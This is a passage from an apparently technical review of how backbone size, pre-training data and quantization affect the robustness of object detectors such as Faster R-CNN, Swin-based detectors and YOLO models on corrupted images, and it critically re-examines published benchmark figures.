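The score on corrupted images rose at every step, but only two of the steps changed size alone. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 added depth and raised mPC by 2.7 points, and going from 32 to 64 groups added width and raised it by 1.1. The step in between mainly changed the design. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a page in the documentation of the toolbox that supplied the models, lists the same training schedule for all four, so differences in training are a less likely cause of the gains than in many other size series.

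The rise in rPC from 50.2% to 56.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss stayed between 17.6 and 18.1 points. If the loss had been a constant 18.1 points, the largest backbone would still have had an rPC of 56.2%. Michaelis and colleagues describe the loss as a fixed penalty for every type of corruption except blur.

Despite the fixed loss, a comparison with better heads suggests that a larger backbone adds some robustness of its own. Cascade Mask R-CNN refines its boxes in several stages and also outlines each object. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it has almost the same clean score as Faster R-CNN with the largest ResNeXt, but it does worse on corrupted images.

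| Change to Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | Clean mAP | mPC |
|---|---|---|
| Larger backbone (ResNeXt-101, 64 groups) | 36.3 → 41.3 | 18.2 → 23.4 |
| More elaborate head (Cascade Mask R-CNN) | 36.3 → 41.2 | 18.2 → 20.7 |

All five detectors with an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone kept about half of their clean score on corrupted images, whatever their head. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that a better head cannot recover the information lost when corruption damages the backbone's features. The detector with the largest ResNeXt backbone scored 2.7 points more on corrupted images than that share of its clean score would predict, which is a form of effective robustness.

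Changing the type of layer improved scores as much as adding layers. Deformable convolutions let a filter adjust the positions it samples to fit the image. A ResNet-50 detector with these layers scored 40.0 on clean images and 22.4 on corrupted ones, about the same as the 32-group ResNeXt-101. A ResNeXt-101 with deformable convolutions scored 43.4 and 26.7, which reduced the drop from clean to corrupted images to 16.7 points. Michaelis and colleagues list this backbone with 64 groups and MMDetection lists it with 32, so deformable convolutions improved its mPC by either 3.3 or 4.4 points, depending on which is correct.

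The backbone's pre-training images can also affect a detector's robustness without any change in size, but the effect depends on the dataset. In an older version of Faster R-CNN, Michaelis and colleagues replaced a backbone trained on ordinary ImageNet with one trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet pictures. On PASCAL VOC, the score on corrupted images rose from 45.7 to 50.6, although the detector itself had trained only on clean photographs. On COCO, the score rose only from 15.5 to 16.0.

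### Swin Tiny, Small and Base on two tasks

Yamada and Otani tested whether larger Swin backbones are also more robust after fine-tuning for a new task. They fine-tuned entire networks for COCO detection, with a Mask R-CNN head, and for semantic segmentation on ADE20K, which has 20,210 training images. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel and is scored by the intersection over union between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

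Small has 24 transformer blocks, compared with Tiny's 12. Base has the same number of blocks as Small but more channels. The last three columns give the relative drop.

| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | Pre-training set and image width | ADE20K (%) | COCO boxes (%) | COCO outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 29 | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 20.1 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Small | 50 | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 15.8 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
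| Base | 88 | ImageNet-1k, 224 pixels | 17.3 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Base | 88 | ImageNet-22k, 224 pixels | 13.0 | – | – |
| Base | 88 | ImageNet-22k, 384 pixels | 11.8 | – | – |

With ImageNet-1k pre-training, Base did worse than Small but better than Tiny on all three measures. Its drop was 1.5 percentage points larger than Small's on ADE20K, but only 0.5 points larger for COCO boxes and 0.3 for COCO outlines. The same detectors produced the boxes and outlines, so the two COCO reversals are not independent.

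The difference on COCO is very small in mAP. If Small and Base both scored 50 on clean images, they would score 41.5 and 41.25 on corrupted ones, and Base would match Small if its clean score were about 0.3 points higher. Whether Base also did worse by mPC depends on the clean scores, which Yamada and Otani describe inconsistently. In the text they call them similar, but in the chart's caption they write that Base did worse on clean images as well.

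Yamada and Otani did not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the reversal. Their ADE20K results for Swin Tiny are another reason for caution. The model's relative drop is 20.1% in the size comparison but 15.3% in the comparison with ResNets. Yamada and Otani describe the same backbone, pre-training set and fine-tuning method both times and do not explain the difference, which is more than three times the gap between Small and Base. With the lower figure, Tiny would be the most robust of the three, and segmentation would become less robust with each increase in size. Tiny's two figures on COCO are much closer, at 18.1% and 18.3%.

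Random variation in the corruptions is probably a smaller problem. According to MMDetection, scores vary slightly because the corruptions are partly random. Michaelis and colleagues report scores of 16.8 and 16.9 on corrupted images for what appears to be the same Mask R-CNN. Scores could vary more between training runs.

These relative drops are not directly comparable with those in the original COCO-C study. A Mask R-CNN with an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 26.5% of its clean score in Yamada and Otani's tests, but 49.9% in the original study by Michaelis and colleagues. Yamada and Otani do not state which severities they used, and milder corruptions would explain much of the gap. Swin Small and Swin Base might rank differently under heavier corruption.

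### The effect of pre-training on ImageNet-22k

Yamada and Otani attributed Base's weaker result to pre-training on ImageNet-1k alone, because a larger model needs more data to regularize it. Comparing two of their Base models tests this explanation fairly directly, since both use 224-pixel images and windows seven patches wide, and the only listed difference is the pre-training set. With the larger set, the relative drop on ADE20K fell from 17.3% to 13.0%, below Small's 15.8%.

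The third Base model had an even smaller drop, 11.8%, but its higher resolution and wider windows of 12 patches may account for part of the improvement.

A higher clean score alone is unlikely to explain the improvement from 17.3% to 13.0%. If the loss in points had stayed the same, the clean score would have had to rise by a third. But ImageNet-22k has many more classes than ImageNet-1k as well as more images, and pre-training on it may also involve more training steps.

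Yamada and Otani write that larger Swin models need the bigger pre-training set, ImageNet-22k, to become more robust in both detection and segmentation. However, they tested models pre-trained on it only for segmentation, not for detection on COCO. The explanation may well hold for detection too.

They also did not test Swin Small with ImageNet-22k pre-training, so one of the four combinations needed to separate size from data is missing.

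| Relative drop on ADE20K | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 15.8% | not tested |
| Base | 17.3% | 13.0% |

If ImageNet-22k had helped Small as much as it helped Base, Small's drop would have fallen to 11.5%, and Base would still have done worse. The reversal would disappear only if Small improved by less than 2.8 percentage points. A gain that small is plausible, because classifier experiments suggest that larger networks often benefit more from extra data. But the published comparison gives only the larger network the extra data, so it cannot show that more data removes the reversal when both networks have the same pre-training.

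### Whether Swin Base overfitted

Yamada and Otani report no scores on the training images, so there is no direct evidence that Base overfitted. Their two descriptions of the clean results also support different explanations. A lower clean score for Base would fit overfitting, while equal scores would better fit specialization to clean images.

Base may have overfitted to ImageNet-1k during pre-training or to the much smaller ADE20K during fine-tuning. The improvement with ImageNet-22k seems to point to pre-training, because the fine-tuning images stayed the same. But a backbone that starts with better features may also be less likely to overfit during fine-tuning.

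More data can also improve robustness without reducing overfitting, because a larger dataset probably contains more blurred or compressed images. In that case, the ImageNet-1k version of Base would have been trained on too few such images, even if it generalized well to new clean ones.

Fine-tuning settings are another possible cause. Yamada and Otani used the settings from the original Swin work, which may have suited Small better than Base. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a network at several learning rates (how much each training step changes the weights). Lower rates reduced both the clean score and the relative drop. They did not vary the learning rate for the different sizes of Swin, so they cannot rule out that the settings favored Small.

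The segmentation results are reasonable evidence that more pre-training data made Swin Base more robust. They are much weaker evidence that overfitting caused it to do worse than Swin Small, and the half-point difference in detection may not need a special explanation.

### ResNet-50 and Swin Tiny at similar size

In the same experiments, the type of backbone made a larger difference than its size. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and Swin Tiny about 28 million. After full fine-tuning on COCO, the ResNet-50 detector lost 26.5% of its clean score and the Swin Tiny detector lost 18.1%. This 8.4-point gap is more than six times the difference between Swin Tiny and Swin Small. Part of the gap could come from training, since Yamada and Otani used different fine-tuning settings for the two backbones.

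A backbone's robustness as a classifier also did not reliably predict its robustness in a detector. Yamada and Otani tested a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. As a classifier, it lost 9.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 15.1% for Swin Tiny. After full fine-tuning for detection, the ResNet lost more than Swin Tiny, 21.8% compared with 18.1%.

The ranking depended partly on how much of the detector Yamada and Otani trained. When they kept the backbone fixed and trained only the head, the ResNet trained with augmentation lost less performance than Swin Tiny under noise, blur and digital corruptions, but not under weather effects. They suggest that full fine-tuning can erase robust features learned through augmentation, while the benefits of the network's design remain. A larger backbone's advantage on ImageNet-C may therefore shrink when the backbone is used in a detector.

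### DetecBench: 61 detectors

Larger collections of detectors also show a benefit of size, but it is hard to separate from differences in design. Across the 61 detectors in *DetecBench*, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), parameter count correlated only moderately with performance on corrupted images. The type of backbone appeared to matter more. Detectors with transformer backbones generally did better on these images than those with convolutional ones, although the convolutional ConvNeXt-B came close.

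The main measure is a detector's lowest mAP under any of 23 corruptions at severity 3. These include the 15 from ImageNet-C and eight that account for scene depth. The detectors failed almost completely on a few of those eight, including fog and motion blur. When nearly every detector scores close to zero in its worst case, a larger one can show little advantage. This probably matters less than it seems, because average scores led to the same general findings.

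The choice of models is a more serious limitation for the question of size, because none of the COCO detectors the benchmark lists comes with two sizes of the same backbone design. Three transformer-based detectors, DINO, Co-DETR and DDQ-DETR, each come with ResNet-50 and Swin Large, so the larger backbone is also of a different type. Their Swin Large versions did better on corrupted images, but parameter count is only one possible reason.

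The moderate correlation is therefore weak evidence about enlarging a single design, since pooling different designs can hide the effect of size.

### Robust Onion: backbone type, depth and size

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested about 45 open-vocabulary detectors from six families. These detectors find objects named in a text prompt instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The main corruptions were pixelation, simulated air turbulence and motion blur. Pixelation at severity $s$ shrinks an image's width and height by a factor of $2^s$, then enlarges it again.

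They measured robustness as the share of the score on clean images that remained after corruption. Robustness had a clear positive correlation with the size of the whole detector, including the part that processes text.

| Correlation with robustness on COCO | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the detector | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Size of the pre-training set | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

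On LVIS, which labels many more classes in the same pictures, the correlations with detector size were slightly lower, from 0.66 to 0.72. Pathak and colleagues call the relationship strong, but values from 0.3 to 0.7 are moderate on their own scale, so their result is closer to DetecBench's than their wording suggests.

They attribute robustness more to the backbone's type and depth than to its parameter count. Detectors with similar backbones usually had similar robustness, even when their other parts differed. EVA-02, a transformer with 303 million parameters, was about as robust as Swin Large with 195 million, and both have 24 blocks. In plots of the networks' internal features, clean and pixelated images overlapped more in the deeper layers than in the early ones. This is consistent with depth improving robustness, but the plots do not test whether adding layers makes a network more robust.

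In their argument about depth, Pathak and colleagues mistakenly count 12 blocks in Swin Base. The standard version has 24, the same as Swin Small and Swin Large. Their results for one family are still consistent with depth helping. The open-vocabulary detectors MM-Grounding-DINO and GLIP are available with three and two sizes of Swin, respectively.

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP on COCO | mAP on pixelated images | Loss (points) | Share kept (%) |
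|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP, Swin Tiny | 46.6 | 26.2 | 20.4 | 56 |
| GLIP, Swin Large | 51.2 | 34.2 | 17.0 | 67 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO, Swin Tiny | 50.6 | 29.3 | 21.3 | 58 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO, Swin Base | 52.5 | 35.7 | 16.8 | 68 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO, Swin Large | 53.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 | 71 |

In MM-Grounding-DINO, the share kept rose by ten percentage points from Tiny to Base, which has twice as many blocks and more channels. It rose by another three points from Base to Large, which only adds channels. Yamada and Otani's networks similarly improved from Tiny to the deeper Small but not from Small to the wider Base. If width helps less than depth, that could explain why Base gained nothing over Small, but not why it did slightly worse. Three sizes are too few to tell whether added width helps less or whether gains shrink with size in general.

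Detectors with larger Swin backbones also lost fewer points, whereas larger backbones in the Faster R-CNN series hardly reduced the loss. The larger Swin models therefore kept a higher share of their score partly because they lost less, not only because they started from a higher score. However, pixelation is only one corruption, and the models did not all use the same training data.

Training data made little difference among the small models. Four versions of MM-Grounding-DINO with Swin Tiny, trained on different combinations of datasets, kept between 58% and 61% of their clean score under pixelation. ImageNet-22k had a large effect in Yamada and Otani's segmentation results, but they changed the data used to pre-train the backbone, whereas Pathak and colleagues compared the data used to train whole detectors. More data may also matter less for Swin Tiny than for Swin Base.

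Pathak and colleagues' results include a small reversal too, in YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector built on a convolutional YOLO backbone.

| YOLO-World version | Clean mAP on COCO | mAP on pixelated images | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 37.5 | 5.3 | 14 |
| M | 42.8 | 9.2 | 21 |
| L | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22 |
| X | 46.7 | 9.6 | 21 |
| XL | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27 |

The X version scored 1.3 points higher than L on clean images but 0.5 points lower on pixelated ones. The higher clean score is evidence against ordinary overfitting. X may have specialized to clean images, or the gap may just be normal variation between trained models. Two other versions of L scored 8.5 and 11.7 on the pixelated images, a difference more than six times the gap between L and X, and the still larger XL did better than all of them.

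## YOLO12 from nano to extra-large: noise, blur and a reversal after quantization

In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested all five sizes of YOLO12 on noisy and blurred images. At full numerical precision, the larger versions lost a much smaller share of their score to noise, but size made hardly any difference under blur. After conversion to 8-bit numbers, the extra-large version did worse than the large one under the stronger noise.

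### The detectors and the test images

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors predict all boxes and classes in a single pass through the network, which makes them fast enough for video. Earlier generations relied mainly on convolution, while YOLO12 relies more on attention, which compares different parts of the image. To limit computation, YOLO12 divides the image's features into four strips and applies attention within each strip.

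Computation per image rises from 6.5 billion operations for YOLO12 nano to 199 billion for extra-large. Tian and colleagues trained every size on COCO without pre-training, so differences in pre-training data, which complicated the comparison of Swin backbones, don't affect this one.

Karimov and colleagues made their own altered copies of the COCO validation set instead of using COCO-C. The changes were reduced contrast, heavy JPEG compression, and two strengths each of Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 30 in the low setting and 35 to 55 in the medium one, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The medium blur mixed each pixel with its neighbours in a square 7 to 11 pixels wide. In another "mixed" set, half of the images received one of these changes and half were unchanged.

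Low blur, reduced contrast and JPEG compression usually cost less than 2% of the clean score, so they reveal little about size.

### Noise and blur at full precision

The last two columns below follow from the clean scores and the relative drops.

| YOLO12 version | Clean mAP | Drop, low noise (%) | Drop, medium noise (%) | Drop, medium blur (%) | mAP, medium noise | mAP, medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
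| n | 40.5 | 24.5 | 59.3 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| s | 47.6 | 18.5 | 47.1 | 12.4 | 25.2 | 41.7 |
| m | 52.3 | 13.3 | 31.6 | 12.3 | 35.7 | 45.8 |
| l | 53.5 | 12.0 | 29.7 | 11.6 | 37.6 | 47.3 |
| x | 55.1 | 11.1 | 27.2 | 11.9 | 40.1 | 48.6 |

Under medium noise, the relative drop in mAP more than halved from YOLO12n to YOLO12x. This is only partly because x has a higher clean score. It also lost fewer points, 15.0 compared with 24.0 for n. If x had lost 24.0 points, its relative drop would have been about 44% rather than 27%.

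Under blur, by contrast, the relative drop stayed between 11.6% and 13.1% across model sizes, and the loss in points grew slightly, from 5.3 for n to 6.6 for x. The larger detectors still scored higher on blurred images, but only because their clean scores were higher. The relative drop was 0.3 percentage points larger for x than for l, a gap small enough to be chance.

The medium blur was milder than the medium noise, but this does not explain the contrast. Medium blur and low noise were about equally harmful for YOLO12x, with drops of 11.9% and 11.1%, whereas low noise was almost twice as harmful as medium blur for YOLO12n.

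One possible reason is that noise hides detail while blur removes it. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels with independent noise reduces the noise's standard deviation from 45 to 15, so a network with more filters may learn better ways to suppress noise without losing the object. Fine detail erased by blur is harder to recover, whatever the network's size. Karimov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

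### Augmentation that grows with size

The gain under noise may not come from size alone, because the larger versions of YOLO12 were also trained with stronger augmentation. The relative performance drop under medium noise shrank most from s to m, by 15.5 percentage points, while the number of parameters roughly doubled. From l to x, the number of parameters more than doubled, but the drop shrank by only 2.5 points.

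Robustness improved most between s and m, the step where the mixup and copy-paste augmentation settings also increased most. The mixup setting tripled and the copy-paste setting more than doubled.

The augmentations known to vary with model size don't add noise, so they may not protect against it. But mixup trains the detector to find objects under a second, overlaid image, which could help with other disturbances. Training the m version with the settings for s would show how much of the gain comes from size, but Karimov and colleagues tested only the released models.

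### YOLOv5 with the same settings at each size

An earlier comparison of YOLOv5 models is better controlled in this respect. In *SimROD*, Ramamonjison, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2021) tested sizes s, m and x before applying their method for adapting detectors to new conditions. They kept most of YOLOv5's default settings, tuned the learning rate for each dataset and did not list any difference in augmentation between the sizes. Within each corruption test, all sizes received images of the same resolution.

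The table gives the score on clean images, the mean score under corruption (mPC) and, in brackets, the share of the clean score kept under corruption. The PASCAL VOC scores are higher than the others because the predicted and true boxes need to overlap by only 50%.

| Dataset | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5m | YOLOv5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 75.9 → 42.4 (56%) | 83.1 → 53.8 (65%) | 87.4 → 62.8 (72%) |
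| COCO | 31.4 → 17.7 (56%) | 36.9 → 22.0 (60%) | 41.6 → 26.6 (64%) |
| Cityscapes | 17.1 → 9.5 (56%) | 19.5 → 11.5 (59%) | 25.7 → 16.6 (65%) |

The larger model did better on corrupted images and kept a larger share of its clean score in every case. A larger YOLO can therefore be more robust without augmentation that increases with model size.

The larger models kept a greater share of their clean score on all three datasets, but for different reasons. On PASCAL VOC, the loss shrank from 33.5 points for s to 24.6 for x. On COCO it grew from 13.7 to 15.0, and on Cityscapes from 7.6 to 9.0, so the share rose there only because the clean score was higher. Ramamonjison and colleagues trained the COCO models from scratch on about 58,000 images, half of the COCO training set, but fine-tuned COCO models for the other two datasets.

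The PASCAL VOC results also allow a comparison of noise and blur. Averaging the published scores within each group of corruptions gives these relative drops:

| Corruption group | YOLOv5s (%) | YOLOv5m (%) | YOLOv5x (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 57.7 | 42.4 | 31.8 |
| Blur | 52.3 | 45.5 | 39.0 |
| Weather | 31.0 | 22.2 | 16.6 |
| Digital | 39.0 | 33.0 | 25.9 |

Size again helped most against noise, but it also helped against blur. From s to x, the drop under noise shrank by 26 percentage points and the drop under blur by 13. YOLO12's near-constant drop under blur across model sizes therefore doesn't hold for all YOLO detectors. The blur tests also differ, since PASCAL-C averages four types of blur at five severities, while Karimov and colleagues report detailed results for only one strength of Gaussian blur.

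Training on the corruptions reduced the larger model's advantage but did not remove it. When Ramamonjison and colleagues trained the PASCAL VOC models on labelled images with the test corruptions, the small model (s) kept 88% of its clean score and the extra-large model (x) kept 93%. The gap between them on corrupted images shrank from 20.5 points to 11.4.

The same augmentation can affect small and large models differently. On corrupted PASCAL VOC images, AugMix raised the score of the smallest model, YOLOv5s, by 4.6 points but lowered that of the largest, YOLOv5x, by 0.5. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment improved both, by 17.8 and 10.3 points. Even with this combination, YOLOv5s scored 60.2, slightly below the 62.8 of a YOLOv5x trained without either augmentation. But among the ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 trained with both augmentations easily outperformed a much deeper ResNet trained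 without them.

### Other YOLO generations

*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026) compares several sizes of YOLOv5, v8, v9, v10 and 11 on COCO and on photographs of workshop tools. It tests them on images altered by salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white), blur, darkening and brightening. It reports that larger models were clearly more robust on COCO.

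Their definition of robustness makes that result harder to interpret. It is the difference between the scores on clean and distorted images, so a higher value would mean a greater loss. But they conclude that models with few parameters are the least robust, so they presumably mean that the larger models lost fewer points.

The tool dataset had only 439 original training images, which augmentation expanded to 12,292. All the detectors had already been trained on COCO. The smallest detectors again did worst under distortion. Niżeniec and colleagues attribute this to having too little data to train small models effectively, but they did not vary the amount of data to test that explanation. The augmented images included milder versions of the noise and blur used in the test, so the results don't show how the detectors handle unfamiliar corruptions.

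The choice of detector mattered little for the tools, where the best and worst models differed by only 2.3 points on clean pictures, compared with 21.0 on COCO. The method of shrinking the images had a far larger effect. Under strong noise, YOLOv8 averaged 29.4 across its sizes with bilinear interpolation, the usual method, which estimates each new pixel from a few nearby ones. With area interpolation, which averages all the pixels that each new one replaces, the average was 78.3. Averaging removes much of the noise before the image reaches the detector. Niżeniec and colleagues added noise to the tool pictures before resizing but to the COCO pictures afterwards, so the noise results are not directly comparable.

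*Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) found a similar contrast between noise and blur, measured in points lost, across released models from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on COCO. The nano versions of YOLOv5, v8 and 11 were among the least robust to Gaussian noise. Under defocus and motion blur, however, the nano versions of these and two other generations lost fewer points than their larger counterparts. YOLO12 n also lost fewer points to blur than x, although its relative drop was slightly larger. A small detector has fewer points to lose, so a smaller loss does not by itself show that it handles blur better.

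In a vendor's own test of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 with Lakera's testing software, Deschenaux found that larger models were not consistently more robust and did worse on low-quality images.

### Quantization and calibration

The clearest reversal in YOLO12 appears only after quantization, which converts a network's numbers to a less precise format so that the detector needs less memory and runs faster on small devices. A network normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). Quantization to INT8 rounds each number to one of only 256 evenly spaced values.

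In a common form of INT8 quantization, a number $v$ becomes an integer $q$:

$$q=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{v}{\Delta}\right),-127,127\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{T}{127}$$

Here $T$ is the largest magnitude that the format can represent and $\Delta$ is the distance between levels. In the quantized network, $q$ represents the value $\Delta q$. If $T$ is 6.35, the levels are 0.05 apart. A value of 2.02 becomes 2.00, and a value of 9, which is out of range, becomes 6.35. Doubling $T$ would bring 9 into range, but the levels would be 0.1 apart and ordinary values would be rounded more coarsely.

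The trained weights are fixed, so a suitable range for them is easy to find. The activations, the values the network computes as it processes an image, change with every image. Static quantization sets their ranges in advance by running sample images through the network, a step called calibration. Clean samples could produce ranges that are too narrow for the activations caused by a noisy image.

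Karimov and colleagues calibrated each YOLO12 model in two ways, each with 1,000 images from the COCO training set. One set was clean, and half of the other had the same kinds of degradation as the test images. They used TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks efficiently, and did no further training.

Dynamic quantization sets activation ranges while the network runs. Its published scores on clean images match FP32 to four decimal places at every model size. This match is surprising if 8-bit rounding affected the computation, since even the much more precise 16-bit format changed some scores slightly. The results are therefore weak evidence that fixed ranges, rather than 8-bit numbers in general, cause the losses in the static versions.

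### The extra-large model falls behind

With calibration on clean images, YOLO12x lost 34.7% of its clean score under medium noise and YOLO12l lost 30.0%. The reversal also holds in absolute terms, as mAP under noise works out to 34.0 for YOLO12x and 35.6 for YOLO12l.

| Test images | l, FP32 | x, FP32 | l, INT8, clean calibration | x, INT8, clean calibration | l, INT8, mixed calibration | x, INT8, mixed calibration |
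|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.5 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Low noise | 47.1 | 49.0 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Medium noise | 37.6 | 40.1 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 35.6 | 36.2 |
| Medium blur | 47.3 | 48.6 | 44.8 | 44.2 | 44.9 | 44.2 |
| Mixed set | 51.0 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 48.0 |

Before quantization, x scored higher than l on every set. After quantization with clean calibration, x scored lower than l on medium noise, medium blur and the mixed set, but still higher on clean images. Under medium noise, x lost 6.2 points to quantization, while l lost only 2.0. The smaller versions remained in order of size, with n at 13.1, s at 21.5 and m at 31.0.

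Calibration on the half-degraded set put x back ahead under medium noise, by 36.2 to 35.6, but x remained about 0.7 points behind under medium blur and fell behind l on clean images as well. Karimov and colleagues count the smaller relative drops for x under low noise and on the mixed set as benefits of the new calibration. However, its absolute scores did not improve on either set. The relative drops shrank because its clean score fell from 52.0 to 50.3.

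On the graphics card used in the study, a developer could have avoided the problem without losing speed by using the 16-bit version of x. It took 18.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 18.4 for the 8-bit version, and was almost exactly as accurate as FP32. The 16-bit versions were also faster at the other four sizes. Quantization to 8 bits may help more on other hardware.

### Irregular entries and single runs

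Several entries make it hard to know how much of the INT8 reversal is real. Under low noise, m lost 17.2% with clean calibration and 22.0% with mixed calibration, while l lost 18.4% and 12.9%. Yet the two versions of each model have the same mAP on clean images to four decimal places, and their drops on the three other reported sets differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. A change in the activation ranges would probably not affect low noise this much and leave medium noise almost unchanged. A faulty test or a copying error seems more plausible.

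These unexplained differences of about five percentage points are as large as the 4.7-point difference between the l and x models under medium noise. If an isolated error caused them, another could have affected the result for x.

Changing the calibration images lowered the x model's clean score by 1.7 points but left its mAP almost unchanged under low noise, under medium blur and on the mixed set. Half of the mixed set consists of clean images, so some of the loss should have appeared there too. One of the two clean scores may be wrong, or results from different quantized versions may have been mixed up. For the four smaller models, the new calibration changed very little apart from the irregular low-noise entries, so it may not have taken full effect.

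Karimov and colleagues report one score for each combination of model, format and test set. They did not repeat the calibration with other samples of images, so the normal variation between quantized versions of YOLO12x is unknown. Rounding in the published percentages is too small to explain the model's 1.6-point deficit under medium noise.

### Why overfitting in training does not explain the reversal

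The quantized and full-precision versions of x come from the same trained weights, and before quantization x led l by 2.5 points under medium noise. If overfitting during training had made x worse than l on noisy images, x should have been worse before quantization too. The 8-bit version of x with clean calibration also scored higher than l on unseen clean images, where ordinary overfitting would be expected to make it score lower.

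Something like specialization could still have happened during calibration. The activation ranges came from clean images, and noise may have pushed more of x's activations outside them. Adding degraded images to the calibration set should then widen the ranges, improving the score on noisy images but lowering precision on clean ones. The scores for x under medium noise and on clean images fit this explanation, but those for blur do not, and no other size showed a similar benefit.

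The trained weights may also contribute for reasons unrelated to overfitting. On clean images, the loss from quantization shrank from 7.2 points for n to 2.7 for l, then rose slightly to 3.1 for x. The largest model may have a few layers with unusually wide activation ranges, which would leave only coarse levels for ordinary values. Quantizing one layer at a time could test this, and Karimov and colleagues suggest such an analysis as future work, particularly for noise.

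## Larger YOLO models that lose to smaller ones, and the causes their authors give

There is little direct evidence that larger YOLO detectors do worse on corrupted images at full numerical precision. Several nano versions lose fewer points to blur and pixelation than larger ones. One suggested cause is that large models learn too much fine detail from clean images, but nobody tested this in the comparisons described here. Smaller models beat larger ones more clearly among detectors trained on small sets of drone photographs, but the researchers tested these only on clean images, and training problems could account for much of the difference.

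### Fewer points lost to blur and pixelation

Apostolidis and Papakostas tested every available size of the released models on 5,000 COCO images with six of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions: fog, pixelation, Gaussian noise, impulse noise, defocus blur and motion blur. For each model they reported the mAP on clean images and how many points it dropped under each corruption.

In YOLOv5, v6, v8, v10 and 11, the nano version lost fewer points than the larger versions to both pixelation and blur. YOLOv5n lost 3.3 points to pixelation and YOLOv6n lost 3.4, among the smallest losses of any model. Every size of YOLO11 except nano was among the worst.

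The larger models probably still scored higher on blurred images. Under defocus blur, the models lost between 3.7 and about 8.7 points, so the losses of any two models differed by at most about five points. In YOLO12, which was not part of this test, the small version scores about seven points higher than nano on clean images. If the gaps in the older generations are similar, the nano versions still scored lower on blurred images, even though they lost fewer points.

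A detector that loses more points may still lose the same share of its clean score. A fall from 40 to 34 is six points and a fall from 54 to 46 is eight, but both are losses of about 15%.

The nano versions had no such advantage under Gaussian noise, and YOLOv5n and YOLO11n were also among the worst models under fog.

### The fine-detail explanation

Apostolidis and Papakostas suggest that larger models have more capacity to learn fine details in the training data, which makes them more sensitive to high-frequency detail and pixel-level structure. The effect they describe is closer to specializing in clean images than to ordinary overfitting, because the larger models generally score higher on unseen clean images.

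The explanation fits blur and pixelation, which remove fine detail. It fits Gaussian noise less well. Noise also disturbs fine detail, but several nano versions were among the least robust to it.

Apostolidis and Papakostas write that "performance" rises with model size in almost every YOLO generation but falls in YOLOX. They presumably mean the loss of performance, since they also call the largest YOLOX models the most robust of all. If so, extra parameters alone do not make a YOLO detector more sensitive to corruption.

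They also mention the simpler explanation that small models have less accuracy to lose, but they tested neither explanation. They trained no models themselves, so they could not change model size while keeping the training the same. They also note that they had no repeated training runs from which to estimate chance variation.

Other results at full precision give the explanation little support. On pixelated images, a larger YOLO-World model scored only half a point below a smaller one. Scores on corrupted images rose with model size in YOLO12 before quantization and in the YOLOv5 models that Ramamonjison and colleagues trained.

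### Solar panels in Madagascar

In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) trained all five sizes of YOLO11 to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs. They used 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the training data and three image widths, which gives 60 configurations. They planned three runs of each with different random seeds, or 180 runs.

All the models started from weights trained on COCO and were then trained for 50 epochs with the same settings, including augmentation. The photographs came from a public collection with 130,500 labelled solar installations. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi put each city entirely into the training, validation or test set, so no model could score well by recognising a neighbourhood it had seen in training.

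They describe the full training set as 8,977 images in one place and 7,180 in another. The second figure is probably correct, because 8,977 is also the total for all three sets.

Their measure is mAP50, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. With all the data and 1,280-pixel images, YOLO11n scored 45.9 and YOLO11s scored 46.4. The table shows the average over the four amounts of training data.

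| Image width (pixels) | n | s | m | l | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| 640 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 42.9 |
| 1,280 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 41.0 | 39.0 |

At 416 pixels, the extra-large model did slightly better than nano, and at 640 it did slightly worse. The gap was large only at 1,280 pixels, where it reached 5.4 points. The large version has fewer than half as many parameters as the extra-large one but did worse at the two lower resolutions, which would not happen if the penalty simply grew with size.

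Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi report that the half-point gap between n and s is smaller than the variation between runs, but they give no figure for that variation. Elsewhere they list the same two configurations at 46.3 (n) and 46.9 (s). These may be the best of the three runs rather than the average, which would suggest that single runs vary by about as much as the gap. In the same list, the best result for x is 45.2, only 1.1 points below n.

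If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx0.82\,s$$

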